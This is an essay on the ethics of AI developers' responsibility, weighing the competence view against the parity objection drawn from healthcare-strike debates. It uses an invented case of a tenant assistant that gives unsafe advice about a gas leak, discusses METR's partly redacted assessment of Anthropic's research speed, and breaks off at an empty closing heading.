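# Do AI developers have safety duties of their own, beyond the responsibility they share with others?

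## What it means to say that developers have a special duty

The responsibility of AI developers, a topic in ethics and law, concerns what developers owe to the people their models might harm, and whether they owe anything that other parties do not. A developer is the organisation that trains a model and decides whether and how to release it. A deployer puts the model to use in a product or service. Regulators make and enforce rules for both, and users are the people who ask the model questions and act on its answers.

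Suppose a developer trains a language model and sells access to a property company, which uses it to build an assistant for tenants' repair requests. A tenant writes that she can smell gas near her boiler, and the assistant tells her to relight the pilot flame and book a visit for the morning. Several parties could have prevented the explosion that follows. The developer could have tested how the model responds to household emergencies. The property company could have made the assistant give the emergency number whenever a message mentions gas. The regulator could have required either precaution, and the tenant could have opened a window and phoned for help. Responsibility is shared when, as here, several parties each have reason to prevent, or to answer for, the same harm.

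A real supply chain may contain several deployers, working in sequence or side by side (*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, 2026). The legal categories also don't exactly match the everyday ones. Under Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, quoted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The property company could therefore become a provider without training anything, by commissioning the assistant and putting its logo on it. One company can also be both developer and deployer. Google builds AI models and uses them to write the summaries above its search results. In June 2026, a German court found the company liable for those summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves, according to *AI and Liability*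 (Schneier, 2026).

Politicians are debating who should be liable when AI causes harm. In the United States, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes a conflict over whether the companies that design AI systems or the people who deploy them should pay when a model does damage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI czar David Sacks want developers to pay under existing liability law, but few precedents define how careful a developer has to be. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).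 European politicians have been having a similar argument since a proposed AI Liability Directive was withdrawn, which Jahangir (2026) discusses with one of them in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

Leading developers have written duties for themselves by publishing frameworks in which they set capability thresholds for their models and promise safeguards once a model crosses one. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects that this leaves each developer to judge which risks are tolerable, even though safety is a property of the whole system and many parties contribute to a failure.

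### Obligation and blame

Backward-looking responsibility concerns who should answer for what has happened, as when we call the developer responsible for the explosion. Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to bring about or prevent something in the future, such as the developer's responsibility to test its next model. Persson and Hedlund (2021) use this distinction to discuss AI in *The future of AI in our hands?*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* illustrates the forward-looking sense with the claim that the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine.

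*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a finer division from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart into four senses of responsibility: an actor can be a cause of an event, have tasks and duties that go with a role, be liable to legal sanction, or be morally responsible. The duties that go with a role are the forward-looking part of the scheme. Causation settles rather little by itself, because several things can be causes of the same event. The paper counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the event. In the gas case, the untested model, the missing emergency message and the tenant's decision to follow the advice all plausibly meet this test.

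A developer can also have an obligation without being to blame. One that could not have foreseen a failure may deserve no blame for it but still be obliged to repair the model once it learns of the fault. A legislator may want developers to compensate victims simply because they can afford to, without thinking they neglected anything. The dispute about special duties is primarily about obligation, and blame becomes relevant mainly when someone has failed to meet one.

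### General and special duties

A general duty is one that everyone has towards everyone, such as the duty not to injure. A special duty is one that only some have, because of what they can do, have done, have promised or have taken on. *What is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (Goodin, 1988), which borrows the terms from Hart, gives the usual examples: duties to our families, friends, pupils and patients. Particular people owe those duties to particular other people. A developer's duty would be special only in who owes it. The tenant has never dealt with the developer and may not know its name, so whatever the developer owes her, it presumably owes to anyone its models might reach.

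Including "what they can do" in the definition raises a difficulty, because being the only person able to help does not by itself make a duty special. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* describes a person in a bar who knows that someone has poisoned her neighbour's drink. She must warn the neighbour, and perhaps nobody else can. But this is the ordinary duty of mutual aid, because anyone else in her seat with the same knowledge would have it too. If she has instead promised a friend to remind him that he gave up alcohol for Lent, a stranger on the next stool does not share that obligation, even if the stranger is well placed to remind him.

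One way to test whether the duty is special is to imagine a public laboratory with the same model, the same equipment and equally good staff, and ask whether it would have the same duty as the developer to look for dangerous failures. If it would, the developer's duty is a general one that happens to fall on developers. If it would not, because it neither made the model nor put it on sale, the duty is special in a stricter sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges, anyone who uses this test has to explain why being well placed to help is not itself a kind of status, or a result of what one has done. This is difficult in the case of developers, who are well placed to find faults in their models largely because they built them.

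### Acts and omissions

Most complaints against developers concern omissions, such as a test nobody ran or a warning nobody gave. But these omissions are part of a larger act, because somebody decided to release the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* separates the distinction between action and inaction from the distinction between doing and allowing harm. An actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance by inaction. A donor who phones a lawyer to cancel a regular payment, and so lets a starving child die, allows harm by acting. Philosophers disagree about how to classify such cases, but the cases are reason enough not to infer that the developer merely allowed the tenant's injury just because the missing gas test was an omission.

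Whether developers do harm or only allow it matters if doing harm is worse. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, think it is no worse, and almost all their opponents disagree. Enabling harm falls awkwardly between doing and allowing. It means removing an obstacle or supplying a means so that someone or something else can do harm, and selling a powerful model to a careless deployer may be an example.

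### The company and its engineers

A developer is an organisation, and it is not obvious that an organisation can have duties. Persson and Hedlund think that companies most probably cannot bear responsibility in a deeper sense. They add that in practice companies act much as individuals do, and that people treat them that way in both law and ordinary speech. Porter and colleagues similarly accept that institutions have moral duties, but they hold that an institution's moral agency ultimately reduces to that of its members.

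The company's duties do not necessarily divide neatly among its staff. An engineer who prepares training data may have no say over the release date and no knowledge of what the safety team found. Porter and colleagues hold that the duties of a role should be achievable for whoever fills it and should not conflict with that person's other duties. On their account, nobody should give an engineer the task of delivering on time if that conflicts with making the product acceptably safe. If a manager does so anyway, much of the fault lies with the company. Engineers may also have duties of their own, such as reporting a fault or refusing to sign off a test that nobody ran. An engineer can end many of these duties by resigning, but the company has no comparable way to end its duties for a model that is already in use.

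### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says that developers have a special duty to make AI safe may mean any of three things:

1. The share claim: preventing harm from AI is a common task, and developers owe a larger part of it than others do.
2. The kind claim: developers owe things that others do not, for example testing a model before release, containing it during tests and disclosing its known faults.
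3. The independence claim: a developer's duty does not lapse because others have the same duty, perform it or neglect it.

A larger share of a common responsibility is easy to confuse with a duty that only developers have, and evidence about expert opinion does not always separate the two. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who gave anonymous ratings over three rounds in late 2025. On a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible), developers of general-purpose models received a median of 4 or 5 on nearly all of 24 risks, while users and affected members of the public were rated moderately responsible at most. These ratings suggest that developers bear more responsibility than users and the public, but not that they alone bear high responsibility, since governments, regulators and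 standards bodies also received 4 or 5 on most risks. The survey's definition of responsibility also combined obligation, capability and causal influence, so an expert could have given developers a 5 only because they have the most skill, or because they have a duty nobody else can discharge.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) combines different kinds and shares of responsibility in another way. It treats development, deployment and use as separate layers and gives each party different work. The developer chooses the data, architecture and training feedback, which the paper compares to a child's upbringing. Responsibility can move between layers by degrees, and a warning or a safer alternative design can shift some of it towards the user.

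A legislator can believe that developers bear the largest share of responsibility for AI safety without believing that they also have a safety duty of their own. Responsibility shared in this way is like pushing a stalled car. If three people push, perhaps the strongest should push hardest, but all three are doing the same thing, and she can ease off if two more people join.

Developers' duties could also differ in kind from those of others without being greater. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, developers know the failure modes of their models but not how customers will use them, while deployers, who are often smaller and less technically capable, adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) draws much the same contrast between developers' expertise and deployers' knowledge of context. If so, it would make sense for developers to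 test and disclose and for deployers to monitor and intervene, and neither duty would have to be greater than the other. This division of duties might also change. On Goodin's account, special duties are ways of assigning general duties to particular agents, and their moral force comes entirely from those general duties. If that is true of testing before release, a state laboratory that did it better could take over the job, and the developer might no longer have a duty to test.

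A duty can be independent without being special. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* includes a case from the philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder in which Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. Had he stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Howard-Snyder concludes that Hans's readiness does not make Franz's act any less wrong. Yet everyone has the duty not to torture. So a critic could deny that developers have larger or different duties than the rest of us and still reject a developer's excuse that a rival would have released the same model. It is much less clear whether duties to prevent harm work this way, since a lifeguard has nothing left to do once another has pulled the swimmer out.

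The independence claim is also narrower than it may sound. A developer can meet its duty by paying an outside laboratory to run its tests, but if the laboratory does nothing, the developer must still make sure that someone tests. Nor does the claim imply that the duty grows when others fail. Doing more than one's fair share because others do less is called taking up the slack, and someone who accepts the independence claim can still believe that a deployer's neglect leaves the developer's duty unchanged.

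An objection to one claim about developers' duties may not apply to another. Singhal holds that the people and institutions in the system should answer for its failures, each according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. This is a reason not to let developers define safety by themselves. But it is consistent with the claim that developers bear a larger share of a common responsibility, since they have a great deal of knowledge, authority and ability to intervene.

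There are several competing positions on these claims. On the competence view, the duty to prevent a harm falls on those best able to prevent it. On the risk-creation view, those who create a danger have a duty to control it, even if others could also help. On the undertaking view, special duties come from accepting a role or making a commitment that others rely on. On the whole-chain view, safety is a task for the entire system of developers, deployers, regulators and users, and no party inherently has a special duty. The parity objection, which comes from Robert Brecher's 1985 defence of striking health workers, is that it is wrong to single out one group for its harmful omissions when other people's omissions do as much harm.

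## The view that those best able to prevent harm must do so

When a child is drowning and several people on the beach can swim, we expect the strongest swimmer to go in. In *Distributing responsibilities* (2001), the political philosopher David Miller asks who should put a bad situation right when several people could, and he calls the obligation to do so remedial responsibility. Under the capacity principle, one of those he examines, agents bear this responsibility according to their ability to carry it out. The competence view applies the same idea to AI, holding that preventing harm from models is mainly their developers' job because developers know more about them than anyone else does and can change them more easily.

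Part of the view's appeal is that it is forward-looking. We can see who could best remove a danger without knowing who caused it or who promised what. The tenant who smells gas needs somebody to have made the assistant safe, and it hardly matters to her whether they did so out of guilt or because of a contract.

According to Miller, the capacity principle seems to combine two factors: how effective a person's help would be and how great a burden helping would place on them. The most effective rescuer may not be the one who would bear the lightest burden. The strongest swimmer, for example, might be so frightened of the water that a rescue would distress him far more than it would a slightly weaker swimmer. Miller concludes that we have to weigh effectiveness against burden before we can say whose capacity is greatest in the morally relevant sense. Ballivian (2019) disagrees in *The Capacity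 to Aid*, using the case of two equally good swimmers, one in a swimsuit and one in work clothes that the sea will ruin. The rescue would be a greater burden for the second swimmer, but Ballivian thinks that both have the same capacity and equally strong obligations. On this account, fear reduces a swimmer's capacity only if it might make him freeze.

Ballivian's example is persuasive partly because a set of clothes is worth so little compared with a child's life. When a precaution costs nearly as much as the harm it prevents, we have to count the cost, either as part of capacity or as a limit on what capacity can require of us. Safety work on AI models can be expensive, so Miller's version is more useful here. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), Miller counts capacity as only one of six factors, along with causal responsibility, moral responsibility, outcome responsibility,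 benefit and community.

### Rare skills and the duty to think about error

In a 1975 debate with the bioethicist Robert Veatch about doctors' strikes, J. David Bleich argued that because physicians have skills other members of society lack, society has "a unique claim upon their services". *The justification for strike action in healthcare* (Essex and Weldon, 2022), a review of the literature on such strikes, quotes the passage. If having rare skills creates such a claim, society should also have one on the few companies that can train an advanced AI model, unless the parity objection defeats the argument.

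But to get from physicians' rare skills to society's claim on them, Bleich also says that physicians who accept hospital appointments agree to make their skills available. A retired surgeon has the same skills but no appointment. If society has a weaker claim on her, its claim on physicians with appointments depends largely on their agreement, and Bleich's argument belongs partly to the undertaking view. Someone who relies on competence alone has to say that society's claim on the retired surgeon is just as strong, or at least that it would be if she were the only surgeon in town.

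Bleich also held that immediate needs create immediate obligations but anticipated needs do not. This principle would suit AI safety poorly, since nearly all testing is meant to help people who have not yet met the problem. A tenant who smells gas tonight would have a compelling claim on the developer, but one who will smell it next year would not. Veatch's opposing view fits developers better. He argued that doctors also have obligations to future patients, which can sometimes justify compromising the interests of present ones.

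Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, gives the competence view a firmer basis, because her argument does not depend on anyone's agreement. She starts from everyone's duty to avoid recklessness and negligence. We are reckless when we knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent when we create one without realising it but should have known better. Someone who burns the brush off a field in a dry summer is reckless if he knows that the fire may spread and doesn't care, and negligent if the possibility never occurs to him. In both cases, he is responsible if the fire destroys his neighbour's barn.

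Douglas rejects the view, held by some, that scientists are exempt from this duty because their job is to seek the truth and others can worry about the consequences. Douglas accepts that a role can reduce a person's general duties. A defence lawyer, for example, does not have to report a client's past crimes. But the lawyer is excused only because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering crime. Nobody has the job of thinking through scientists' errors, and often nobody else could do it. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on earth. The physicist Hans Bethe investigated and found that this was impossible. Douglas asks who but the project's scientists could have foreseen the danger and ruled it out.

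Most of the decisions she has in mind are much smaller. Scientists adjust a method or decide how to classify an ambiguous result, and the published paper may not show that they had a choice. Developers make many similar decisions, such as how many household emergencies to include in a safety test and what score counts as a pass. In the gas case, a tenant loses an evening if the assistant tells her to leave the building because of a harmless smell, but she may die if it tells her to relight the pilot flame during a real leak. The developer should therefore demand much stronger evidence before it lets the model reassure people than before it lets the model alarm them. Outsiders can hardly make this decision for the developer if they don't know it exists.

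Douglas writes about individual scientists, but the argument may be stronger for companies. An engineer who works on one component often cannot tell how the finished model will behave. The company can combine what its engineers know, order more tests and postpone the release.

Douglas thinks that scientists' duty of care has the same basis as everyone else's, and that expertise does not create a new type of duty. She compares scientists with drivers, who must also take due care, and finds no qualitative difference between the two responsibilities. Scientists have a much heavier burden because they can do more harm and usually work in unfamiliar conditions.

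### Ability under five principles

Persson and Hedlund ask who should guide the development of AI, and take five principles from the debate about responsibility for climate change:

- Effectiveness: responsibility should go to those who can achieve most with it. This favours big companies, influential international organisations and the governments of powerful countries.
- Equality: everyone should have an equal share of responsibility, or else the shares should be whatever makes the risks and benefits of AI most equal.
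- Desert: those who create risks or potential benefits should have more responsibility, which in practice means companies, governments and people who work with AI.
- Need: people who are more vulnerable to AI should have more responsibility (because influence comes with it), or less (because they have burdens enough), or responsibility should go to whoever will protect them best.
- Ability: responsibility should go to those with the relevant knowledge, money, control or political influence.

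They find that ability matters whichever principle we prefer. This is weaker support for the competence view than it sounds, because ability matters in different ways under different principles. If we want a particular result, such as protecting the most vulnerable, then someone's ability to produce it is a reason to give them the task. If we want to share responsibility equally for its own sake, ability only limits what duties people can have, because nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do. This limit excludes the incapable but does not imply that the most capable must act. Under the desert principle, duties would tend to fall on capable companies, because the companies that create risks also tend to be the ones that can control them. One could accept this and still think that creating the risk, rather than being able to control it, is what obliges them to act.

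Persson and Hedlund come closest to the competence view when they reverse "ought implies can". "Can implies ought" is false as a general rule, since we can build plenty of things we shouldn't. But they suggest that it makes sense, to a degree, when we already agree that a task needs doing and are only asking who should do it. In that case, anyone who can help should, as long as the most able don't have to bear an unreasonable share of the burden.

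A common objection is that this view punishes people for being skilled. Persson and Hedlund reply that responsibility is partly a benefit because it has to come with influence, since it makes little sense to hold someone responsible for a matter and give her no say in it. This reply works better for steering AI development, which is their topic, than for routine safety work. A company gains little influence by spending a month checking its model's answers about gas leaks. Another possible reply is that developers acquired their skills in order to build and sell the product that needs checking. That seems right to me as a matter of fairness, but it relies on what developers have done as well as on what they can do.

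The need for influence also affects when a developer's duty is strongest. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run a copy. The developer still knows more about the model than its users do, but it cannot recall or repair their copies, so it has to do most of what its competence allows before release.

### A worked example

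Suppose that a model's expected harm over a year is 100, measured in the same units as costs. (Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, all added together.) The developer can remove 60 of this by testing and retraining the model, at a cost of 5. Each of the model's thousand deployers can remove 0.05 by adding warnings and filters, at a cost of 0.1.

| Who acts | Harm removed | Cost | Net benefit |
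|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| One deployer | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| All 1,000 deployers | 50 | 100 | −50 |

The developer prevents 12 units of harm for each unit it spends, and a deployer prevents half a unit. On the competence view, the developer should act, but the deployers have no duty to, because each would spend two units for every unit of harm it prevented.

The developer could prevent 60 units of harm and the deployers 50, but there are only 100 units in total, so at least 10 must be units that either side could prevent. Once the developer has acted, the deployers could remove at most 40 more, still at a cost of 100. At these costs, nobody has a duty to prevent the last 40 units.

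The answer depends on counting costs, as Miller recommends. If the deployers' precautions prevented 70 units of harm in total, the deployers would be more effective as a group than the developer. Judged on effectiveness alone, they would have the duty, and they would spend 100 units to prevent 70. Lawyers also count costs when they look for the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent a loss at the lowest cost.

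The view can also give duties to both developers and deployers. Suppose someone sells a ready-made filter that cuts each deployer's cost to 0.02. If the filters together catch 40 units of harm that the developer's tests miss, each deployer prevents 0.04 units of harm at a cost of 0.02 and ought to install one. If the filters catch only faults that the developer has already repaired, the deployers would together spend 20 and prevent no further harm. They cannot know which is true unless the developer tells them what it has tested.

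Now suppose that a regulator learns to test models itself, and that 4 of the developer's 5 units of cost go to finding faults and 1 to repairing them. If the regulator can find the same faults for 3 units, the cheapest arrangement is for the regulator to test and the developer to repair, at a total cost of 4. The developer must give the regulator access and fix the faults the regulator finds, but it no longer has a duty to test, even though its model, staff and plans have not changed.

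Small details, such as the number of models tested, can change who should do the testing. Suppose the regulator's laboratory costs 20 to set up. If it tests ten models, the setup cost is 2 per model and the regulator's total cost of finding faults is 5 per model, so the developer should go on testing. If it tests forty, the setup cost falls to 0.5 per model and the total to 3.5, so the regulator should take over.

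### When competence moves

The competence view could move the duty to anyone who can test better, which may seem sensible when that is a regulator but less so when it is a rival company. If a rival invented a tool that could find the model's faults at a cost of 1, then on this view it ought to check its competitor's model and would do wrong by refusing. Most people would probably think that the rival was being generous if it helped, and that the developer was at fault if it had counted on this. A defender of the view could answer that the rival's true cost is higher than 1, because it would be giving away a commercial advantage. That may be so, but then the first developer has to test its own model because of its rival's business interests, which is a strange reason for owing something to the tenant.

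People can also change how able they are to prevent harm. Persson and Hedlund argue that if we have moral reasons to want a group to take on more responsibility, we may all have a duty to help that group become more able. A government that wants independent testing therefore cannot use its lack of a laboratory as an excuse indefinitely.

A developer can also become less able to prevent harm, which raises a more serious problem. If a company's duties depend on what it can do, which in turn depends on what it knows, then it can apparently reduce its duties by not looking for faults. A developer that never tests its model on household emergencies does not know about the gas fault, and so seems less able to prevent the explosion than one that ran the test.

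The usual reply is that people can have a duty to find out. Douglas follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who counted wilful blindness to the size of a risk as a form of negligence. She thinks it is often easier to judge what a scientist should have foreseen than what an ordinary citizen should have, because scientists constantly discuss the implications of their work with one another.

This reply can be put in terms of competence, since a developer can be good or bad at finding things out, and can do it at low or high cost. Suppose the developer in the example does not know how to remove the 60 units of harm, but a preliminary study costing 2 would have a one in four chance of showing how. If the study succeeds, the developer can gain the net benefit of 55, so the expected gain is a quarter of 55, or 13.75, which is much more than 2. The developer should therefore do the study, and its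 ignorance does not excuse skipping it.

The reply works less well against a company that has dismantled its ability to find out. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who testified against the company in 2021, said she realised she had to leave when it dissolved its civic-integrity team. If a developer disbands the team that could have done the preliminary study for 2, the study might now cost 20, which is more than the 13.75 it can expect to gain. The competence view then implies that the developer no longer has to do the study. The view can explain why disbanding the team was wrong, since keeping it may well have been the cheapest way to prevent harm. It less easily explains why the developer should still owe the study afterwards, at the higher price. That duty seems to depend on the idea that people must make good the losses they cause, which has little to do with who is most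 able to prevent harm.

### What outsiders can check

Suppose a developer says nobody could have foreseen the gas fault. To assess this claim, we would need to know what tests were available, what earlier versions of the model did and what the engineers had noticed. The developer is best able to judge the claim because it has the most access to this information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how far this problem extends. It examines how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Faster research matters for safety because it leaves less time to find one model's faults before the next arrives. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven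 weeks at the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay them but gave them free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Most readers cannot follow the reasoning behind this estimate, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers. A developer might make this argument out of concern for safety or about its competitors, and readers cannot judge how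 good it is in any particular case without seeing the missing information. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know where they are relying on trust.

The public and private versions of a report can also leave different impressions. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also drew on the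 private version. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Much of the relevant knowledge is inside the company, as the competence view assumes. But some of it is there because the company doesn't share it, and outsiders who get access can use it well. An earlier review by METR (2026), published in May, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey with too small a sample and questions that were not detailed enough. Anthropic had the data, but METR's reviewers were better at recognizing its limits. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it too.

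On the competence view, the less a developer discloses, the more it must do itself to prevent harm, because fewer other people can. Often the easiest way for it to prevent harm will be to tell someone else enough to check its conclusions. Developers therefore have a reason to disclose information even if they never promised to. There will be exceptions, because some information would help attackers or speed up a dangerous race, and the developer may be the only party that can tell which information this is.

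### Skill and authority

The worked example began with an expected harm of 100. To produce that number, someone had to decide how an injury compares with a loss of privacy, or a thousand wasted evenings with one death. Even if a developer is the best judge of how often its model gives bad advice about gas, it may not be the best judge of how many false alarms we should accept to prevent an explosion.

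Persson and Hedlund warn that if responsibility requires influence, giving more responsibility to the most able also gives more influence to people who already have a lot of it. They point out that technical knowledge is only one relevant ability, and that knowledge of ethics, political science or development studies could be just as important. They also expect that involving more groups in decisions about AI would spread its risks and benefits more equally.

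The developer can have the main responsibility for testing a model, estimating how often it fails and explaining the options, while a legislature or regulator decides which risks are acceptable. These roles can never be completely separate, because people who choose how to run a test also influence what everyone else learns from it. For this reason, Douglas thinks outsiders could take over scientists' responsibilities only by supervising every stage of the research, with the power to change decisions along the way. She thinks this would be unacceptable because it would destroy scientists' autonomy. Losing autonomy seems less serious for AI developers. A company that sells a product to landlords does not have a physicist's claim to be left alone, and we already accept close supervision of companies that make aircraft and medicines.

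### What competence supports

Competence supports the share claim more strongly than it supports the other two claims about developers' duties. As long as developers can prevent much more harm than others, and much more easily, they should do a larger part of the work. Whether they can may vary from one danger to another. A developer is probably best placed to retrain a model that gives bad advice about gas, but the property company is probably best placed to make sure somebody answers the emergency phone.

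There is weaker support for the claim that developers' duties differ in kind from everyone else's. At present, the developer may be the only one able to retrain the model or reveal what its own tests found, so it has tasks that nobody else has. But a public laboratory with the same model, equipment and staff would have the same tasks. The developer is then like the woman in the bar who alone knows about the poisoned drink and has to speak up because of a duty that everyone has. Douglas's comparison between scientists and drivers leads to the same conclusion.

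Competence gives almost no support to the independence claim, because it makes the developer's duty to the tenant depend on what the regulator does. If the regulator has already found the gas fault, the developer has no reason to search for it again, and if the regulator becomes better at testing, the developer can stop. If the regulator then neglects its work, perhaps because its budget has been cut, the developer may again be the most able party willing to act and have to resume testing.

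## The objection that other people's omissions do as much harm

If rare skills give society a claim on physicians, as Bleich thought, then health workers seem morally obliged not to strike when patients might die. In *Striking responsibilities* (1985), the philosopher Robert Brecher wrote that many people think staff of Britain's National Health Service have this obligation because a strike might well lead to deaths. He considered this position untenable unless we demand sainthood, and thought that its loudest defenders often "bear the greatest responsibility, on their own grounds, for needless death and suffering".

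Essex and Weldon's review of 23 papers on strikes in healthcare quotes more of Brecher's argument. He held that the circumstances of medical workers "are not relevantly special". He thought that unless we all agree that human life overrides every other value in all circumstances, a striker whose omissions cause a death has nothing to justify morally, at least at first sight.

An invented example shows one way to reconstruct the argument behind the key phrase, "on their own grounds". A health minister condemns nurses for striking because a patient may die without their care. The minister assumes that anyone who could have prevented a death but didn't is responsible for it. But the minister has also declined to pay for a second dialysis unit, knowing that some patients will die on the waiting list. By the same principle, the minister is responsible for those deaths, which may outnumber the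 deaths the strike will cause. The minister can accept that responsibility or drop the principle, but can't consistently apply it only to the nurses.

Brecher was writing about health workers, so using his argument to defend AI developers extends it and changes who benefits. He was defending employees, often against people with more power over the health service than they had. A developer is a company, and in a dispute about safety its position is usually closer to the hospital's than to the nurse's.

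### Refuse collectors and insurers

According to Essex and Weldon, Erich Loewy, another writer on strikes, argued in 2000 that uncollected garbage and unprocessed sewage are as dangerous as untreated pneumonia or appendicitis, and affect more people. If health workers are special because stopping their work is dangerous, refuse collectors are special too. Loewy also pointed out that much of health workers' work does not save lives.

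Loewy did not go as far as Brecher. He accepted that health workers' roles carry obligations, though limited ones, and thought that only almost inconceivable conditions could justify a total strike. He proposed judging a particular strike by the nature of the work, any earlier commitment to the people it serves, the circumstances and who is supposed to benefit.

In 1979, Wolfe asked whether some American doctors were always on strike, since they collectively refused patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, or left the poor to junior staff in shabby clinics. As the question suggests, it is easier to notice that a service has stopped than that nobody ever provided it. News outlets will probably report that a developer has disbanded its safety team, but probably not that a regulator never had one, even if the missing team does as much harm.

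Paul Neiman (2011), in *Nursing Strikes*, objects that the debate focuses on nurses and patients and ignores the rest of the healthcare system, in which many parties have competing interests. Suppose an insurance company raises its rates, so that fewer people can afford enough cover. Patients may get worse care as a result, unless hospitals provide more charity care or taxpayers pay more towards programmes for the uninsured. Neiman concludes that no linear chain of responsibility leads back from poor care to a single culprit. The same seems true of the gas explosion, which happened only because a developer, a deployer and a regulator all left something undone.

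### The exchange with Glick

Brecher's article appeared in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in June 1985. That December, the Israeli physician Shimon Glick replied in *Physicians' strikes* (1985). He saw little justification for strikes in general and even less for doctors' strikes. He asked whether doctors should not "stand above the common herd" and set an example. The following March, the journal printed Brecher's *Health workers' strikes: a rejoinder rejected* (1986) alongside Glick's *Health workers' strikes: a further rejoinder* (1986). Glick refused to answer what he called a "plethora of derogatory remarks" and thought their philosophical differences were too broad for a short reply. He repeated that all strikes that endanger human lives are unethical.

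Essex and Weldon report that Glick, in the further rejoinder, put health workers in "a special class" because they deal with human lives and because they have voluntarily undertaken a commitment to the people they serve. Loewy's example of refuse collectors works well against the first reason, since they also deal with human lives, if less visibly. It works less well against the second, which doesn't depend on how much harm a strike does. If Glick is right about commitment, two people's omissions can do equal harm even though only one of them has broken a promise.

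Glick also compared striking doctors to airline pilots who threaten to parachute out mid-flight and leave their passengers without a pilot. The example is powerful, but it combines several reasons for condemning the pilot. Nobody else on board can land the plane, the passengers bought their tickets on the understanding that someone would, and the pilot flew them up there. A pilot who goes on strike before take-off leaves the passengers at the airport, inconvenienced but safe. Most strikes are probably more like this. Essex and Weldon know of no healthcare strike in which all the staff walked out on the patients most in need. When Israeli doctors went on strike for over four months in 1983, emergency care continued and the strikers set up alternative clinics.

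A developer that abandons a model its customers already depend on is rather like the pilot with the parachute, and one that decides not to build another model is like the pilot who stays on the ground. The developer in the gas case skipped a test and went on selling, which is more like taking off without checking the fuel. Unlike strikers, who withdraw a service, this developer provided one without taking enough care. If releasing the model counts as an act, a comparison between omissions may not apply to this case.

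Glick also argued that strikers deliberately punish an innocent third party to put pressure on someone else. In a later essay, *Physicians' Strikes: Ethical and Halachic Considerations*, he compared this to holding hostages, and cited an Israeli Supreme Court decision against keeping Lebanese prisoners as bargaining chips. Christensen (2025), in *Striking and the Means Principle*, sets out the best case for this type of objection, that strikers harm innocent people as a means to their own ends. Brunning (2023), in *Revisiting the comparison between healthcare strikes and just war*, doubts that most strikers intend any harm to patients, because they intend to deny their employers labour and at most foresee the harm as a side effect.

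None of this counts against the developer, which was not using the tenant to put pressure on anyone. But the developer also lacks the strikers' best defence. Strikers can often claim to be trying to improve care for later patients, while a company that skips a test is usually just saving time or money.

The two sides also disagree about how much harm strikes do. Glick was convinced that they always cause unnecessary deaths, even when hospitals keep emergency services open. Essex and Weldon reply that the empirical literature does not show a rise in mortality, and that several studies found little effect on patients when hospitals had made other arrangements. But *Beyond the Picket Line* (2023) cites a study by Gruber and Kleiner of nurses' strikes in New York State. Among patients admitted during a strike, deaths in hospital rose by 18.3 per cent and readmissions within 30 days by 5.7 per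 cent. If 20 in every thousand patients would normally have died, that means between three and four more deaths per thousand. Patients who needed a lot of nursing fared about the same whether or not hospitals brought in replacement staff.

These disagreements matter because the parity objection assumes that different people's omissions do equal harm. Hospitals count deaths carefully, yet researchers still disagree about the effects of strikes. Nobody has comparable figures for a missing AI safety test, let alone for a regulator's failure to write a rule.

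### The objection applied to developers

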